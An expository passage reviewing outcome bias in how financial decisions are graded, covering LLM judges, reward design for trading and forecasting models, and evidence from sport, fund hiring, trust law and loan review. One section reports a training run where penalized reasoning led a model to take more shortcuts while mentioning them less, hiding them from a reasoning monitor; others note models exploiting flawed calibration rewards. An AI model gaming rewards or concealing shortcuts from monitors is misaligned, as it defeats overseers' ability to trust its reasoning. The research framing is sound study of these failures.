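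Giving a judge criteria may not be enough to stop style from affecting its verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models compare pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair padded. The padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts toward the longer summary when the judges had no criteria, and 9% to 14% when they did. It moved at most 2% when the judges had to write notes with quotations for each criterion and then score from those notes alone. The study gives no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently, but the method is easy to copy. For the Norvale memo, the grader would write down the 1.8% loss and the 1.5% limit before scoring the position size.

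Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. With the observed correlation of 0.39, nine judges were worth 2.2. By the same formula, three would be worth 1.7, and no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

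A high kappa doesn't prove that grades are right, as Kohli's result on a non-financial task shows. Judges with the same taste in writing would also agree with one another. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from a small Qwen model instead of one, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Does a high grade predict anything?

Hiding returns removes outcome bias, but graders may still reward fluent writing, and a high grade would then predict nothing. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this objection. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament, people rated 5,190 written rationales without seeing the forecasts. Their ratings correlated 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count) but only 0.07 with forecast accuracy. Length was almost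 unrelated to accuracy. The raters also agreed poorly with one another (average kappa 0.24).

The same study suggests more structured grading can work better. Karvetski and colleagues had GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales on sixty features, such as the use of past frequencies and signs of extreme confidence, and combined the feature scores into one. The combined score correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season, where luck matters less.

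On the rationales that people had also rated, the model's score correlated more strongly with the accuracy of single forecasts than the human ratings did (0.23 against 0.07). The model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers chose the score's weights to predict accuracy and GPT-4o was given the forecast as well as the reasons. In a later test, on questions that resolved after GPT-4o's training data ended, the human ratings did slightly better for single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16) but worse for forecasters (0.33 against 0.46).

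The scores were better for identifying weak rationales than excellent ones. Forecast accuracy rose steeply with score within the lowest-scoring third and changed little above it. A fund could treat a low grade as a reason to review a trade, but it should not put much weight on the difference between a 4 and a 5. The same limitation would apply if a developer used the grades as training rewards.

A fund can measure style bias immediately, unlike luck. It can write short, long, cautious and confident versions of the same memo and compare the grades. It is harder to find out whether sound memos lead to higher returns. Share prices may already reflect any argument based on public information, so investments backed by a well-reasoned memo could earn no more than those backed by a poor one. None of these studies compared rationale grades with investment returns, and consultants' ratings of fund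 managers are only roughly equivalent to such grades.

### Testing grades against later results

To test whether its grades are valid, a fund should grade every memo, including those for trades it rejected, and store the grades where nobody can change them. A year later, someone other than the graders calculates the correlation between grades and returns. Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast with other recent forecasts on the same question, so that forecasters were not penalized for answering hard questions. A fund can similarly take the return on each memo's trade and subtract the average for all memos written in the same month.

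For 80% power, the number of independent memos needed to detect a correlation of $r$ is roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{2.80}{r}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a correlation of 0.19, as in the forecasting tournament, would take about 220 memos. Returns are noisier. Suppose the better-graded half of the memos beats the other half by 4 percentage points a year, and returns within each half have a standard deviation of 30 points. The correlation would be only 0.067, and detecting it would take about 1,800 memos. The fund could get an earlier answer by asking analysts for probabilities of specific events, such as Norvale repaying its loan on time, and comparing the grades with the accuracy of those forecasts.

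The fund may use results to change how it grades future memos, but never to change a grade it has already given. When Karvetski and colleagues compared the model with human raters, they likewise chose the weights using 28,542 forecasts from three seasons, then applied them to rationales from the fourth. No forecast's outcome affected its own score, and with so many forecasts, no single outcome could have had much effect on the weights.

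A fund with 300 memos has too little data to estimate sixty weights, and would do better to keep a few criteria and weight them equally. With 300 memos, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation extends about 0.11 in each direction, so a measured correlation of zero would rule out a relationship as strong as the one in the forecasting tournament, but not one as weak as the 0.067 in the example.

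## Training runs that used these labels as rewards

When a developer uses labels as training rewards, the model learns from any luck they contain. The harm this does depends on the reward. Developers have tried rewarding models for realized returns, for returns adjusted by a grade for the written reasons, and for accurate probabilities.

### Stock picks rewarded by their returns

*Trade-R1* trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to pick Chinese shares. For each trading day, the model read a summary of news and market data along with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. It then wrote its reasons and chose shares. The basic reward $r$ was their return over the next ten days, minus the index return and trading costs. The training data ran from July 2024 to June 2025, and the test data from July to October 2025.

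Two other versions of the reward also used a rationale score $s$ between 0 and 1. A language model judged whether the evidence supported the reasons, whether the decision followed from them and whether the decision fitted the evidence, and $s$ was the average of these three scores. One version added the score to the return, as $r+2s$. The other multiplied the return by a factor that depends on the score:

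$$R=\begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The table shows the results on Chinese shares and on US shares, which the researchers used only for testing.

| Reward | Return, Chinese shares | Rationale score, Chinese shares | Return, US shares | Rationale score, US shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.6% | 0.90 | 16.9% | 0.77 |
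| Return only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 12.6% | 0.66 |
| Return plus score | 39.4% | 0.96 | 11.4% | 0.76 |
| Return multiplied | 37.8% | 0.97 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

Training on returns alone raised the Chinese return by 5 percentage points and halved the rationale score. In the US, the untrained model earned more than any trained one, which is consistent with the researchers' view that the model had memorized past winners. But its lead over the best trained model was only 1.6 points, and both models' results varied by about 4 points from run to run.

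The high rationale scores on Chinese shares are weak evidence of better reasoning, because training rewarded the model for raising that score. On US shares, the best of the trained models scored 0.777 and the untrained model scored 0.774.

The researchers repeated each training run five times but tested all the resulting models on the same four months of prices. The differences between runs therefore measure randomness in training, not luck in the market. By the square-root rule for fund managers, a four-month record reaches statistical significance on average only if the information ratio is about 3.4, almost seven times the 0.5 that wins clients for professional managers. The trained models also took more risk for their returns than the index did. Their Sharpe ratios on Chinese shares were between 3.03 and 3.07, compared with 3.31 for the index.

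### Luck inside the weighted reward

Both adjusted rewards still contain the realized return. To show how much this matters, the table gives the reward for a share that ends 4 percentage points above or below the index purely by chance, assuming $r$ is in percentage points.

| Rationale score and result | Return only | Return plus score | Return multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, share beats the index | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
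| 0.4, share beats the index | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 0.9, share trails the index | −4.0 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| 0.4, share trails the index | −4.0 | −3.2 | −6.4 |

Under every version, a poorly argued pick that did well earns far more than a well-argued pick that did badly. Multiplying makes the rationale count for more, with a gap of 2.0 between the two scores instead of 1.0. But it also widens the gap between good and bad luck from 8 to 10. For a move of size $x$ in either direction, that gap is

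$$(0.5+s)\,x+(2-s)\,x=2.5x,$$

whatever the rationale score, compared with $2x$ for the return alone. Relative to the effect of reasoning, luck still matters less under the multiplied reward in this example (10 to 2) than under the added one (8 to 1).

The researchers argue that multiplying suppresses noise, because a lucky gain with worthless reasons counts only half. But a loss with worthless reasons counts double, which amplifies noise in losses. The formula also rewards risk when the rationale score $s$ is above 0.75. A bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $x$ has an average return of zero but an average reward of $x(s-0.75)$, so with a score of 0.97, a fair bet of 4 points earns about 0.9. Clients in Pollmann and colleagues' experiment similarly paid advisers for taking risks that happened to succeed. On Chinese shares, the largest fall in value was 12.0% for the model trained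 with this formula and 9.8% for the untrained one. The formula can't be the only cause of the larger fall, because the model trained on return plus score had the same 12.0% fall.

The multiplied reward avoids one flaw of a simpler product, $r\times s$. Under that formula, the penalty for a 4-point loss is 3.6 with a rationale score of 0.9 but only 1.6 with a score of 0.4, so worse reasons reduce the penalty. When the researchers tried the simpler product, the average rationale score was 0.71 on profitable picks and 0.58 on losing ones. With the multiplied reward, the average on losing picks was 0.97.

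The researchers stopped training at a preset step, before the model had fully converged. They leave open whether longer training would teach the model to fool the judge.

### Reasons written to fit later prices

*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used later prices both to select the example rationales and to set the rewards. It combined each share's returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted them for volatility, and converted the result into one of five labels worded like analyst ratings. The top 15% became "strong buy" and the bottom 3% "strong sell".

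Xiao and colleagues built the example rationales from the recommendations of commercial models, which did not show their full reasoning. Other models worked backwards from each recommendation to plausible reasons for it. The finished examples supported the decision that matched the return-based label. In the last stage, the researchers also trained the model on its own answers that had predicted the right direction. The training data could therefore include a persuasive case for buying a share that rose by luck.

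In a test covering June to August 2024, the finished model earned 8.1% on Nvidia shares, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1, and had the highest return on three of the six assets tested. Xiao and colleagues excluded those three months from the training data, which ran from January 2024 to May 2025, but the model still trained on the nine months after the test, when news and prices could reveal how the companies had fared. A three-month test could not distinguish the effect of this look-ahead leakage from skill.

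### Forecasts scored against events

A forecasting reward also depends on the outcome, but under a proper scoring rule, luck only adds noise, which averages out if the model trains on enough events.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and on 100,000 computer-generated questions. The reward was the negative Brier score. On 1,265 later questions, the loss fell from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question. Market prices were still much better, at 0.151. They trained on each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes made the model overfit. A developer with only a few hundred resolved loans would be tempted to train on them repeatedly, which could cause the same problem.

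In a 2026 comparison, Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule between runs. The table shows the results on 965 other questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

| Reward | Brier loss | Calibration error |
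|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The events in the test questions happened 28.5% of the time, so a forecaster who always stated that figure would have a Brier loss of 0.204. The untrained model's loss was 9% lower than this, and the best trained model's was 19% lower. All five rules produced a significant improvement. The differences between rules are less certain because the table reports only one training run per rule. In that table, the Brier-trained model had a very slightly lower Brier loss than the log-trained one, but when the researchers trained three models with each rule, the Brier-trained models averaged 0.166 and the log-trained models 0.165.

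Turtel and colleagues estimate that, under every rule, more than half of the improvement came from removing a systematic bias in the probabilities. Tiwari's correction curve for LendingClub loans improved probabilities without retraining the model, so a lender might get part of this gain with a correction curve alone.

*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to credit work. It turned the risks that US companies must disclose into dated questions, such as whether DraftKings would report by June 2025 that a state's laws had forced it to stop taking bets there. A language model found the answers in later filings. After a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5,609 questions, its Brier loss on 500 new ones fell from 0.238 to 0.198, and its calibration error fell from 0.142 to 0.029. Before training, it had done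 worse than a constant forecast (0.224). On 68 questions about revenue and sales, the loss rose slightly after training. Because the answers came only from companies' own filings, an event that a company never disclosed would count as not having happened.

Ye and colleagues trained a model that searches for its own evidence. Training lowered its Brier loss on questions with several possible answers from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale from 0 to 2. Most of the gain came from better probability estimates rather than better searching. With the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's, while the articles the trained model found lowered the loss of various readers by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. A version trained on one date per event had a loss of 0.668.

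All four studies tested models on different events from those used in training, so a model could not have improved its score by memorizing lucky outcomes. *Trade-R1* ran a comparable test by moving its return-trained models to US shares, where they did worse than before training.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

A proper scoring rule can still train a dishonest forecaster if the training program rescales the score. Many of these runs used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The program then gives answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, the value

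$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}},$$

and makes answers with a positive value more likely. Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation is not.

For example, suppose a group for the 3% loan contains two forecasts, 2% and 4%, which are equally far from the truth. If the borrower repays, the 2% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.0012. If the borrower defaults, the 4% forecast is better by 0.0388. Over 100 such loans, the 97 small advantages and the 3 large ones each add up to 0.1164, so the two forecasts score equally well overall. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage the same size, so the 2% forecast wins 97 times and loses 3 times, and the model learns to state lower probabilities.

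Ye and colleagues derived where this leads. If $\sigma_1$ is the spread of the group's scores after a default and $\sigma_0$ the spread after a repayment, then in large groups the training favors not the true probability $q$ but

$$\tilde q=\frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1+(1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

When the forecasts are close to the truth, $\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ is approximately $(1-q)/q$ under any smooth proper rule, and the formula squares the odds. A 3% PD becomes 0.1%, and a 10% PD becomes 1.2%. The second is below the 4.8% cutoff, so a lender would approve a loan that loses money on average. As the forecasts fall, the target falls further, until both are near zero.

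Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, observed this in simulated data with known probabilities. By the end of training, their model gave the lowest available forecast for every event with a true probability below 50% and the highest for every event above 50%. They then trained a language model to predict the results of real gene experiments. Its calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although its yes-or-no accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%). Ye and colleagues likewise found that dividing worsened the probabilities but not the accuracy of the top answer. In Turtel and colleagues' 2025 runs, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, and 7.9% were without it.

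A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore miss the problem. But removing the division in the 2025 runs led some answers to drift into gibberish or switch languages. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for this, which reduced it but did not eliminate it.

The same division would distort rewards for decisions. In a group, some answers might approve the 3% loan while others refuse it. A default costs 20 times what a repayment earns, but after the division a repayment rewards approval exactly as much as a default rewards refusal. The model would learn to approve any borrower with a PD below 50%. Without the division, realized profit is a very noisy reward, but it is correct on average, so the model would learn the 4.8% cutoff after enough loans. Both *Trade-R1* and *Trading-R1* divided by the standard deviation, so days with unusually large gains or losses counted for less in training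 than in the portfolio.

### Answers chosen to suit the score

Rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to guess confidently, because a lucky guess earns as much as an answer with good support. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one copy of a small model this way and another with a Brier penalty on its stated confidence $c$:

$$R=\mathbf 1\{\text{correct}\}-\big(c-\mathbf 1\{\text{correct}\}\big)^2.$$

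The questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The calibration error was 0.37 for the copy rewarded only for correct answers and 0.03 for the copy whose stated probabilities were also scored, while accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On unfamiliar types of question, the calibration errors were 0.46 and 0.21, compared with 0.40 before training. This is the most direct evidence that scoring probabilities improves on rewarding only correct answers, although the questions had fixed answers and did not concern finance.

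The correctness term is necessary because the model chooses its answer as well as its confidence. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with probability $p$ of being right expects a reward of $-p(1-p)$. It would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong, with a confidence of zero, than one with a 60% chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models sometimes exploit rewards with this flaw. Adding the correctness term changes the expected reward to $p^2$, which rises with $p$.

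A trading model could do the same by proposing a hopeless trade and giving it a 0% chance of profit. The forecasting models could not do this because they did not choose the questions. Damani and colleagues' correction would not be enough for lending or trading, because it rewards the chance of a profit and ignores its size. A loan with a 6% probability of default would get an expected reward of 0.88, while the risky asset would get 0.11, even though the loan loses money on average and the asset makes money.

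### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers can also reward or penalize the reasoning itself. Turtel and colleagues deliberately rewarded only the probability in their comparison of scoring rules. One danger of rewarding the reasoning is that the model may change what it writes without changing what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalized shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task, and the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but solution features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in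 which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, a monitor relying on the written reasoning would have missed 11 of every 100 shortcuts at the start and 46 of every 126 at the end. Someone who counted only mentions would have thought the model was improving.

Grading rationales could have a similar effect on a lending model. If the grader deducts points when a memo states that one customer accounts for 40% of sales, the model can raise its grade by refusing such borrowers or by leaving out the fact. A grader with the decision file can catch the omission, but cannot tell from the file that the model approved the loan because it remembered the borrower's later success. A developer could grade only the final memo and keep the model's working notes out of the reward, so that the notes remain useful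 for detecting such reasons. Google's run did not test that arrangement.

### The missing comparison

The best evidence that models learn something that holds for new events comes from training with proper scoring rules, without dividing by the standard deviation. Even this evidence is indirect about the effect of luck, because none of these studies changed the training outcomes to see whether the model changed with them. None of them compared realized returns, blind rationale grades, scored forecasts and simulated returns as rewards by training the same model on the same financial decisions with each.

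Researchers could run that comparison with simulated borrowers like those in *ProbabilityBench*, whose true chances of default are known. For each reward, they would train one model, redraw the defaults from the same probabilities, and train a second. If the two models' approvals differed by more than those of two models trained on identical data, the extra difference would measure how much the models had learned from luck. Comparing each model's approvals with the 4.8% cutoff would show whether it had learned to lend well. A model rewarded only for its rationale grades might be unaffected by luck and still approve bad loans with well-written memos. *Trade-R1* could not test for this because its rationale rewards always included the return.

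## What investment firms, lenders and courts show

Researchers can't assign outcomes at random outside the laboratory, but they can look for cases where luck decided between two nearly identical results. The clearest cases come from sport. Financial records provide more evidence about the cost of following results than about outcome bias itself.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

A basketball team that loses by one point has played about as well as one that wins by one point. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined whether professional coaches treat the two results differently. *The Blame Game*, an article by one of the three in Behavioral Scientist, summarizes the findings. In more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point won about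 as many of their next five games as teams that won by one.

The coaches also reacted to their opponents' luck with free throws, which the defending team can't interfere with. A team takes about 25 free throws a game, so making 80% of them instead of 70% is worth 2.5 points. When opponents shot that much better, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. Betting markets could hardly predict which team would be luckier, so good coaching probably doesn't affect it.

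Lefgren and colleagues' 2011 working paper, on American football, includes a model of the bias. A coach is unsure whether the current plan suits the team. If it does, the team's average winning margin is $h$, and if it doesn't, the average is $\ell$. After a game with margin $P$, an unbiased coach multiplies the odds that the plan is right by

$$e^{(h-\ell)(2P-h-\ell)/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the margin. (This leaves out the chance that the right plan changes between games.) A biased coach also multiplies the odds by a factor $\gamma$ after any win and divides them by $\gamma$ after any loss, although the margin already contains that information. Suppose $h$ is 3, $\ell$ is −1 and $\sigma$ is 12. Going from a one-point loss to a one-point win should raise the odds by about 6%. If $\gamma$ is 1.2, it raises them by 52%.

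A fund can narrowly beat or miss its index, and a loan department can finish slightly over or under its budget for losses, so researchers could look for the same jump in how clients and managers react. They couldn't do this with a single loan, because there is no narrow margin between repayment and default. None of the financial studies below uses this design.

The comparison shows that the result itself caused the change of line-up, but not that the coaches thought the old line-up was wrong. A coach whose employer judges by results may change something just to be seen to act, and employers do seem to judge this way. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) measured luck in European football by injuries to opponents' players and found that it significantly affected whether clubs dismissed their managers.

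Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the same line-up pattern in the NBA, in women's and college basketball and in American football, although it has weakened over time. According to BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, the original researchers estimated from a model that hasty changes made each team lose about one extra game per season.

### Coaches' ratings of players

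A line-up change is only an indirect judgment of a past decision. Performance ratings are closer to a label, and *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes* (Ferguson, 2025) examines those that coaches gave professional football players. After narrow losses, coaches sharply lowered the ratings, and player turnover tripled.

The bias was worse when a rating drew on less complete objective measures of performance. An outcome can be fair evidence when the file is incomplete, but even then a narrow loss contains almost no information about any player. The coaches may have used the result to fill the gaps anyway. If so, a fuller decision file would reduce outcome bias even among reviewers who know whether the loan defaulted. This part of the evidence is weaker, because chance decided the narrow games but not which aspects of play had good measures.

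Ferguson also found that outcomes affected what information the coaches collected afterwards. If a bank assembles its review files after loans have ended, defaulted loans could also get a different kind of file from repaid ones. Freezing each file on the decision date avoids this difference.

### Hiring fund managers after good returns

Plan sponsors, the organizations that run pension plans and similar funds, hire outside managers to invest the money. Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, examined 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors hired managers after large positive excess returns, which did not continue after the hiring. They dismissed managers for several reasons, including poor returns. Goyal and Wahal found that when a sponsor replaced one manager with another, keeping the old one would have produced about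 the same excess return.

*Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) compared the managers that sponsors hired with those they could have hired in 5,245 US hiring decisions from 2002 to 2017. A typical candidate had about a 1% chance of being chosen. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of past performance raised that chance by 29%, and having a personal connection to the sponsor raised it by 18%. Over the three years after hiring, the hired managers earned 0.93 percentage points less in total than the available managers who were not hired. Public pension plans accounted for the whole shortfall.

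These figures don't prove outcome bias, because a manager's past returns are some evidence of skill. The question is how much weight they deserve. Suppose managers' true advantages over the index average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point a year, and luck adds a standard deviation of 4 points a year. If a manager has beaten the index by 5 points a year for three years, a sponsor should expect a future advantage of

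$$5\times\frac{1^2}{1^2+4^2/3}\approx 0.8\text{ points a year.}$$

The cost of moving the money could use up much of that. The sponsors' records don't show what they expected, so they may have known that the advantage would be small. Weak returns after hiring also don't prove that the chosen managers lacked skill, since a manager who attracts a lot of money may find it harder to invest well.

Experiments can separate these explanations more easily. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which most students chose the investment with the clearly higher expected return. After a bad result, 23% of students switched to the worse investment for the next round, compared with 2% after a good result.

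Estimates vary on how much sponsors lose by moving money between managers. Institutional Investor's *The Futility of the Chase* reports research by Stewart and three colleagues on institutional managers from 1985 to 2000. The previous year's best performers took in almost twice as much new money as the worst, then trailed them by 3.2 points in the first year. Stewart's group put the total loss from moving money at \$20 billion a year. Goyal and Wahal's comparison of fired managers with their replacements implies a much smaller loss, not counting the cost of switching.

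### Paying chief executives for luck

When the oil price rises, an oil company's profits usually rise too, whoever runs it. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2001) used oil prices, exchange rates and average industry performance to measure the part of a company's results that its chief executive did not control. Chief executives' pay rose as much for a dollar of lucky performance as for a dollar of performance in general. This was true even of salaries and bonuses, which boards can adjust.

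The oil-price evidence identifies luck better than the pension data do, because no executive sets the world price. It also shows that boards often fail to make the adjustment that Holmstrom's theory recommends, even when the cause of the luck is public. But boards may want executives to anticipate and respond to oil price changes, in which case some of the extra pay would be deserved.

Bertrand and Mullainathan favor a different explanation, in which executives gain control over how their pay is set and take more when profits make it easy. If they are right, hiding the oil price from the board would do little good, since the executive could find another justification for higher pay. A bank should similarly ask whether its reviewers overvalue lucky loans by mistake or because the lending department influences their pay.

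### Trustees and the rule against hindsight

US trust law explicitly requires judges to ignore how an investment turned out. A trustee invests money on behalf of others, who may sue if the trustee was careless. Section 8 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for the states, sets the standard for judging the trustee. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Reviewing compliance*, which enacts that section, requires courts to consider the facts and circumstances at the time of the decision, "and not by hindsight." The Massachusetts Legislature's *Determination of compliance with prudent investor rule* omits the last phrase, which may make little difference because the rule still refers to the time of the decision.

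This standard resembles a decision file but is slightly wider. For example, a decision file would leave out a fraud that a company was hiding when a trustee bought its shares. The fraud was still a fact existing at the time, although the trustee may have had no way to discover it.

Judges can't be blind to the outcome, since a loss is usually the reason for the lawsuit. The rule therefore requires them to disregard something they know, and plain instructions of this kind had weak or no effect on mock jurors. New Hampshire's version, *Reviewing Compliance*, from the state legislature (the New Hampshire General Court), is more specific. Under it, courts judge the trustee's conduct and not the return, and failing to match a financial index is not evidence of a breach. This excludes one argument instead of relying only on the judge's self-control. A court could go further by deciding whether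 the trustee was prudent before hearing how large the loss was.

The evidence on how well courts resist hindsight is indirect. In an experiment by LaBine and LaBine, also described by Lefgren and colleagues, participants acted as jurors in a malpractice case against the therapist of a potentially violent patient. Knowing the outcome influenced their views of what the therapist should have known and done. Conklin describes a failed attempt to reduce hindsight bias in state judges. Neither study involved a trustee, so they don't establish whether judges follow Section 8.

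Even a judge who followed the rule perfectly would see a biased selection of decisions. A trustee who puts a retiree's savings into one risky share and doubles the money is unlikely to be sued. The rule can protect careful trustees who had bad luck, but it does not address careless decisions that made money. Similarly, a bank that reviews only its defaulted loans will miss careless loans that were repaid.

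### Independent credit review in banks

According to the consultancy Protiviti (2020), reviewers can use information from other departments and still count as independent under the 2020 credit review guidance from the FDIC and other US regulators. But they must challenge that information, keep an independent view and not rely on the information alone.

Independence protects a loan review from people who want the loan to look good, such as the officer who approved it. It doesn't address outcome bias, because the reviewer can still see the borrower's payments. That access is useful because a bank needs to know how risky its loans are today, and a borrower who has missed two payments is riskier than one who hasn't.

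The same grade becomes misleading if the bank also uses it to judge the original approval. Suppose an officer soundly approved a loan at a 3% probability of default, and the borrower's main customer then went bankrupt. The reviewer should downgrade the loan, but the officer's decision was still sound. If the bank trained a lending model on such grades, the model would learn to avoid borrowers who resemble those who were unlucky.

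The bank could keep two labels for each loan. A reviewer would grade the approval within days, before the first payment is due, and later reviews would update only the label for the loan's current risk. The bank could also compare the early grades with the eventual defaults.

### Consultants who look beyond returns

Investment consultants advise plan sponsors on which managers to hire. They make their recommendations before the returns are known, so later luck can't affect their judgment. They also base them largely on qualities other than past performance, which makes the recommendations a useful test of whether experts can recognize good investing.

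*Picking winners* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013), a working paper later published in 2016, used annual surveys of about 29 consultants from 1999 to 2011. With other ratings held constant, a US share fund at the top for past performance received about half a recommendation more than one at the bottom. The difference was more than six recommendations for "soft" investment factors, such as a capable portfolio manager and a consistent philosophy, and 1.2 for quality of service, including useful reports.

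Gaining recommendations from a third of the consultants increased a fund's size by about 10%, or \$0.8 billion, within a year. But with each fund counted equally, recommended funds returned about 1 percentage point a year less than the others. This seems to be because they were much larger. Even after allowing for size, Jenkinson and colleagues found no evidence that the consultants had picked better funds.

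Past returns may have influenced the soft ratings. The consultants knew each fund's earlier returns, and although the analysis controlled for the past two years, a consultant's belief that a manager is capable could come from a lucky run five years earlier. The same consultants also made the recommendations, so a strong relationship between the ratings and the recommendations is unsurprising. The study shows that qualitative judgment of this kind had little value, but not how well the consultants would have done without seeing any returns.

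For *Virtual Reality* (2021), Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues later obtained the recommendation lists of three large consultants through the UK regulator. From 2006 to 2015, the recommended products returned 0.20 percentage points a year less than similar products, before fees. The consultants had claimed an average advantage of 1.73 percentage points. Part of the discrepancy arose because the consultants compared their choices with market indexes, and institutional products as a whole beat those indexes before fees. Products that consultants had stopped recommending beat the indexes by just as much.

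### Analysts who rated funds in public

Morningstar, a research company, has published forward-looking ratings of funds since 2011. Its analysts interview the managers, write a report and choose one of five levels from Gold to Negative. They consider people, process, the parent company, past performance and price.

Cheng, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *What Should Investors Care About*, compared these ratings with those of a machine learning model that Morningstar introduced in 2017 to rate funds its analysts didn't cover, imitating how they rate. The table shows their results alongside those for sponsors and consultants.

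| Who chose or rated | Compared with | Difference in later returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plan sponsors (Goyal and colleagues) | Managers they could have hired | −0.93 points over three years |
| Consultants, US shares (Jenkinson and colleagues) | Other funds, counted equally | About −1 point a year |
| Three consultants (Cookson and colleagues) | Similar products | −0.20 points a year |
| Morningstar analysts, Gold rating (Cheng, Lu and Zhang) | Benchmark | +1.46 points a year |
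| Morningstar's model, Gold rating (Cheng, Lu and Zhang) | Benchmark | +0.41 points a year, not significant |

Most of the analysts' advantage over the model came from which funds they chose to cover. Cheng, Lu and Zhang rebuilt the model and applied it to all funds. Among the funds the analysts covered, it identified good ones as well as the analysts did, but it failed among the rest. Similarly, a model that a bank trained on its reviewers' grades could work well on the kinds of loan the reviewers had picked and poorly on others.

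The written reports contained information that the ratings left out. Among funds with the same rating, a report one standard deviation more positive in tone predicted a return 0.27 percentage points a year higher, relative to funds of the same style. Gold-rated funds with more negative reports did worse later. This is some of the best evidence that written reasons about investments can predict returns, although the study measured tone by counting words and did not grade the reasoning.

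Other studies support the analysts' ratings less consistently. An early draft of *Going for Gold* (2014) found little evidence that the analysts identified better funds over periods of up to six months. The published version (Armstrong, Genc and Verbeek, 2019) found significantly higher returns for the funds in which analysts had the most confidence. Morningstar reports that higher-rated funds have done better on average than lower-rated ones, but that highly rated funds have not beaten their indexes on average. The ratings could therefore help an investor choose among actively managed funds, but might not help one who is willing to buy an index fund.

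The analysts can't be compared fairly with the consultants, because the two groups rated different funds for different clients. Low fees could raise the returns of a highly rated retail fund, for example, though Cheng, Lu and Zhang found similar results before fees. Both groups graded funds before the returns existed, so the timing of the grade can't explain why only the analysts had some success. Outsiders could check the analysts' record from published ratings, but Cookson and colleagues needed a regulator's help to check the consultants' record.
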